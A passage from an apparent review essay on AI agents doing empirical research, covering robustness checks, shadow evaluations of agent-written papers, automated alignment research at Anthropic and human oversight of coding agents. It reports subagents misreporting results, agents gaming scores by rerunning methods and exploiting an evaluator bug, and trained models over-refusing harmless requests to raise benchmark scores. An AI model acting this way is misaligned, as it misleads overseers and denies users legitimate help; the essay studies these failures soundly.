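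Reporting all specifications (combinations of analysis choices) shows whether a result depends on one of them, but someone first has to list the specifications. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from the agents' analyses in Bertran and colleagues' study did not fit the fixed list of categories, and that one such choice changed a conclusion.

Independently rerunning the same code on the original data exposes invented numbers and programming errors, but it repeats any biased analysis choice. New data provide a stronger check, because a false positive has only a 5% chance of being significant again in a single preselected test. The person or agent doing the rerun should not know which result to expect. In *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, a confirmatory prompt raised the rate at which the coding agent Codex confirmed reproducible results from 62.1%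 to 74.1%, but lowered the rate at which it detected irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%.

### Many analyses as an open robustness check

Gao and Xiao turned the agents' ability to produce many analyses into a test of published papers. Their method works as follows:

1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimate from the authors' data and code.
2. Another lists the choices that the data allow, such as different samples, outcome measures and statistical models.
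3. A third rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to test for significance before anyone has seen an estimate.
4. A fourth writes a script that runs the selected combinations.
5. A fifth checks the script, which has to be corrected until no serious error remains.

The order of the steps prevents the agents from choosing analysis options based on the results they give. The checks in step 5 were also necessary, because one agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and its numbers would have looked plausible.

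Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. Depending on the paper, 22% to 100% of specifications gave an effect in the same direction as the original, and 0% to 78% gave one that was also significant. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of specifications that used the paper's definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, so readers can focus their debate on that definition.

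These shares aren't probabilities that a finding is true. A real but modest effect will miss significance in many specifications, especially those that use less data, and near-identical specifications are each counted separately. The shares also depend on the agent that judged validity, which rated the authors' own main choice invalid in three papers. The papers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether the agent was right.

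### Why a hundred agents are not a hundred analysts

It is tempting to treat agreement among agents as confirmation. But they all use the same data, so running more of them does nothing to reduce sampling error. Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. If the errors from those choices have a correlation of ρ between any two agents, the average of n agents is only as reliable as that of

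n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Gao and Xiao's agents show how strong these habits can be. All 50 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation. A researcher who ran only Opus would have seen no sign that there was a choice to make. To measure trading volume, 34 of the 35 agents using OpenAI's models counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

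Mixing models from several companies reveals more of the possible analysis choices, but models can also miss the same ones. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend. None calculated relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in the original finance study had done so. Gao and Xiao suspect this was partly because their instructions to the agents asked for an average change per year.

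## Interpretation, open-ended judgement and human review

After the analyses are run, somebody has to decide what the results mean, whether they answer the question and what to try next. Two studies from 2026 tested how agents perform when no person makes these decisions, with seemingly contradictory results. Experts rejected both papers that the agents wrote in one study, but in the other, agents beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers. The agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

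### Two unpublished papers and six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer like a conference submission.

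Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can control a language model's personality by treating traits as directions in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The other was about building an alarm for models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when the model becomes less accurate on new data, such as patients from a different hospital, but not when the data change harmlessly. It has to work without the right answers for the new data.

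For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and web access. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for more readable drafts. The graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made predictions about this expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' initial ones. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents (helper sessions) misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five.

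### Where the agents' judgement failed

The personality agent chose a poor measure. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed. The grader called this measure weak and potentially circular, and also criticised the agent for picking its five traits by hand.

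The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded, too broadly, that no such signal could. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions. On artificial changes to the data, this alarm had an AUROC of 0.76, meaning that it ranked a harmful change above a harmless one 76% of the time. On real changes, its AUROC fell to 0.60, compared with 0.50 for chance.

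Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never resumed its search for a new one. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the result was weak, and repeated this until it was left with its least interesting idea.

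In fifteen rounds of revision, the session that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run a different experiment. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

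### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, might have preferred their own approach to the question, and co-wrote the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews, but could release the full logs for only one paper because the other paper was still unpublished.

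The study also lacks a human comparison, since no researcher new to the question attempted it in the same six days. NeurIPS rejects most papers written by people too. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings. The detailed criticisms are therefore more informative than the scores, because a flaw such as a circular measure is serious regardless of who wrote the paper or how long they had.

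### Ten alignment failures with a fixed score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents worked on a problem that already had a measure of success. The experiment covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving users or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the other agents.

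The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark. If it closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean is zero.

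The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents entirely. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then selected the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark for two more tests. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and had another AI hold adversarial conversations with the trained models and rate their worst behaviour. The conversations were the cleaner test because nobody had used them to choose the method. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

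The claim that the methods largely preserved the models' other abilities is weaker. The check rejects a method only if a capability score falls by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The score for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is hard to explain all ten as noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

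### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is not direct

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues had the proposals implemented and tested them on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures.

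The researchers could not revise a proposal after seeing its score, while the agents tried about 150 scored methods per failure and learned from the results. The number of attempts alone could explain the clean sweep. Suppose the agents' methods were no better on average than the human proposals, and every score was an independent draw from the same distribution. With 150 agent methods and about four human proposals, the highest score would come from an agent with probability

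150 ÷ (150 + 4) ≈ 97%.

The agents would then win on all seven failures more than 80% of the time. Such wins wouldn't show that the agents had better ideas, but they would still be useful if another attempt is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so almost any working method would have won. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

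Thirty runs that began with one of the human proposals did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups could read the same survey of published methods, so even the agents without a proposal had access to a lot of human research. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method used the same basic mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. Starting five agents from five different proposals added variety at first, but most of it disappeared within about 20 methods.

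### Does a fixed measure explain the difference?

People may contribute most where someone still has to choose the measure, and least where a sound measure already exists. This would explain the results of both studies, but so could other differences between them.

| | Shadow evaluations | Alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a research question | Improve three to five benchmark scores |
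| Feedback | Reviews of the draft by AI | A score for each method |
| Attempts | One paper per question | About 150 scored methods per failure |
| Standard of comparison | A paper at a leading conference | Proposals that people could not revise |

Additional experiments by Chen and colleagues give a better test, because they changed the measure but kept the model and the search method the same. When agents optimised a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, that method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

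The same happened with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Three teams of agents each optimised a different benchmark, and the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero. Some methods improved the score by making the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

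A measure can therefore be fixed without being sound. In the main experiments, people improved the measures by choosing several benchmarks for each failure and inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. This supports the part of the explanation about sound measures, but it doesn't show that agents would have chosen worse benchmarks, because people chose them in every condition. The AutoBenchmark results described earlier, in which human direction made benchmarks harder, don't settle this either.

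An earlier Anthropic study also fits this pattern. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a task that is scored automatically. However, Wen and Kirchner worked on both studies, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Some failures in the shadow evaluations had little to do with the choice of measure. An agent can give up too early or leave its budget unspent even when the measure is perfect. Anthropic's system made this less likely by starting a new session for each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues used a somewhat similar loop when they repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agent stopped early, the loop gave it a new AI review and set it to work again. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days without making a new contribution.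 This suggests that persistence is not enough without useful feedback, but it was only one run.

Researchers could test this more directly by repeating the TabPFN question with a fixed collection of real datasets and a fixed score for the alarm. If agents then succeeded, the missing measure was probably the main obstacle. If they still failed, something else would also have to be contributing, such as how they search for ideas or interpret weak results.

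### Mathematicians who revised their question

People can still have a lot to decide even when the goal is precise. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search tool, for three months. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 200 each.

Bäuerle and colleagues use "intentmaking" to mean discovering and refining a goal by working with the system. The user tries a version of the problem, looks at what the search produces, and changes the problem description, the constraints or the score. They describe this as a cycle, because interpreting one result helps the user decide what to ask for next.

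The kissing number problem, for example, asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. With coins on a table, the answer is six, but in higher dimensions it is often unknown. The measure is clear, since a valid arrangement with more balls is better. Yet in-house experts found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked it for a search program with a time limit, and let the program and the arrangement improve together, than when they asked it for an arrangement directly.

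In-house experts also found that important constraints often became clear only after the first results, and that a candidate could raise its score by returning an unexpected data type that the evaluator mishandled. The interface therefore offers a short test run and an AI critic that looks for known exploits before the user starts a search that may take days.

Even when the measure is fixed, people can contribute by changing how the system approaches the problem. Bäuerle and colleagues built the tool they studied and had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much people's revisions improved the results, or whether an agent could have made those revisions.

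Krentsel and colleagues argue that software users also discover what they want by seeing results. Someone who lets an agent handle refunds may realise only after it has paid out its first four-figure refund that large ones need human approval.

Revising the aim is a normal part of exploration, but it affects what a researcher can conclude. A mathematician's new arrangement of balls is valid however many versions of the problem they tried, because anyone can check it. In an experiment on tool X, however, switching the measure from merged changes to releases after seeing the data carries the same risk as p-hacking, so the researchers would have to test the new measure on new data.

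### How developers oversee agents

If people keep the decisions about aims and interpretation, they also have to check the work those decisions rest on. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents and identified four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, plan the work with it, watch it while it runs and review the result.

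In an empirical study, a researcher could keep the held-out data from the agent, agree on an analysis plan, watch for unexpected changes to the evaluator and read the final code. The early steps can save a lot of reviewing. An agent without access to the held-out data can't tune its method to them, so nobody has to search the code for signs that it did.

Developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers describe the developers' aim as "efficient, not perfect" oversight. This approach is reasonable for a small change with good tests, but risky if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, because one misunderstanding can affect both.

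Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all were experienced programmers. The interviews are useful for finding out what such developers do, but they can't show how common each practice is or how many errors it catches.

*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways people can trust testing agents too much. An engineer may accept the agent's choice of what to test, its expected results or its claim that the evidence is sufficient. In one invented scenario, an agent updates the tests for an industrial control system after the requirements change, then asks a second agent to check how different inputs interact. The second agent reports no failures, but it has tested only one kind of interaction. An engineer who reads only the summary would not notice the gap.

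The list comes from theory, and Enoiu acknowledges that it has no case-study evidence yet. Enoiu suggests measuring how often people accept incorrect claims, inspect the evidence or overrule the agent. A research team could do this by planting a few known errors in agents' reports and counting how many its reviewers find. The count would also show whether reviewers become less careful after a long series of correct reports.

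### When output grows faster than reviewing time

More output leaves less time to review each item. At the company described earlier that set out to double its merged changes, developers opened about twice as many pull requests, while the share that people reviewed fell. If the reported shares apply to the same pull requests, the number with any human review rose from 18.9 to 30.1 a month per developer, but the number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose only from 8.3 to 9.3.

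Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and finds 80% of faults when spending 30 minutes on each change. With 20 changes, two of them faulty, the reviewer misses 0.4 faults a week on average. The team then starts using agents and produces 40 changes, four of them faulty.

| How the reviewer spends the ten hours | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes on all 40, finding 50% of faults | 2.0 | 2.0 |
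| 30 minutes on a random 20 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 30 minutes on the 20 that a model ranks as riskiest, including three of the faulty ones | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The ranking helps only if the model ranks well, and the reviewer still misses four times as many faults as before, although output has only doubled. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewer found serious problems but didn't make clear which mattered most. The study also doesn't show whether the AI reviewer could recognise good work, because both papers were bad and it never recommended accepting either.

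Reading transcripts closely takes even longer. If the hundred hours of log analysis in the study by Kirgis and colleagues covered all five runs, each run took about 20 hours to analyse. At that rate, analysing the 60 runs that Chen and colleagues used to test human starting ideas would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks.

Chen and colleagues reduced this work in two ways. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the results. Claude Opus 4.8 also monitored the code and later read the agents' transcripts for signs of cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that another model would have noticed.

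A search loop is easier to review because most of its output is discarded. Chen and colleagues used agents to propose 1,601 methods but selected only ten for the final tests, so people can concentrate on those ten and the evaluator that ranked them. Reviewers can skip less in open-ended research, because an early decision to abandon an idea can affect everything that follows.

### Who answers for errors

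Publication rules usually make the human authors responsible for a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Authors have to disclose how they used such tools and answer for the whole manuscript, including any parts a tool produced. They are therefore responsible if an agent invents data and nobody notices before publication.

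Kirgis and colleagues followed this practice in their own paper. They state that they used AI for tasks such as coding, log analysis and copyediting, that they verified its output at each phase, and that the core team takes full responsibility for the contents. Readers can learn from such a statement whom to hold responsible, but not how thorough the checks were. It would be more useful if it also listed which code, data and transcripts a person had read and which only a model had checked.

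Authors can't rely on peer review to find the errors they miss. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees judge the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions and that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two figures are compatible. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, each rejects about half of the papers the other accepted.
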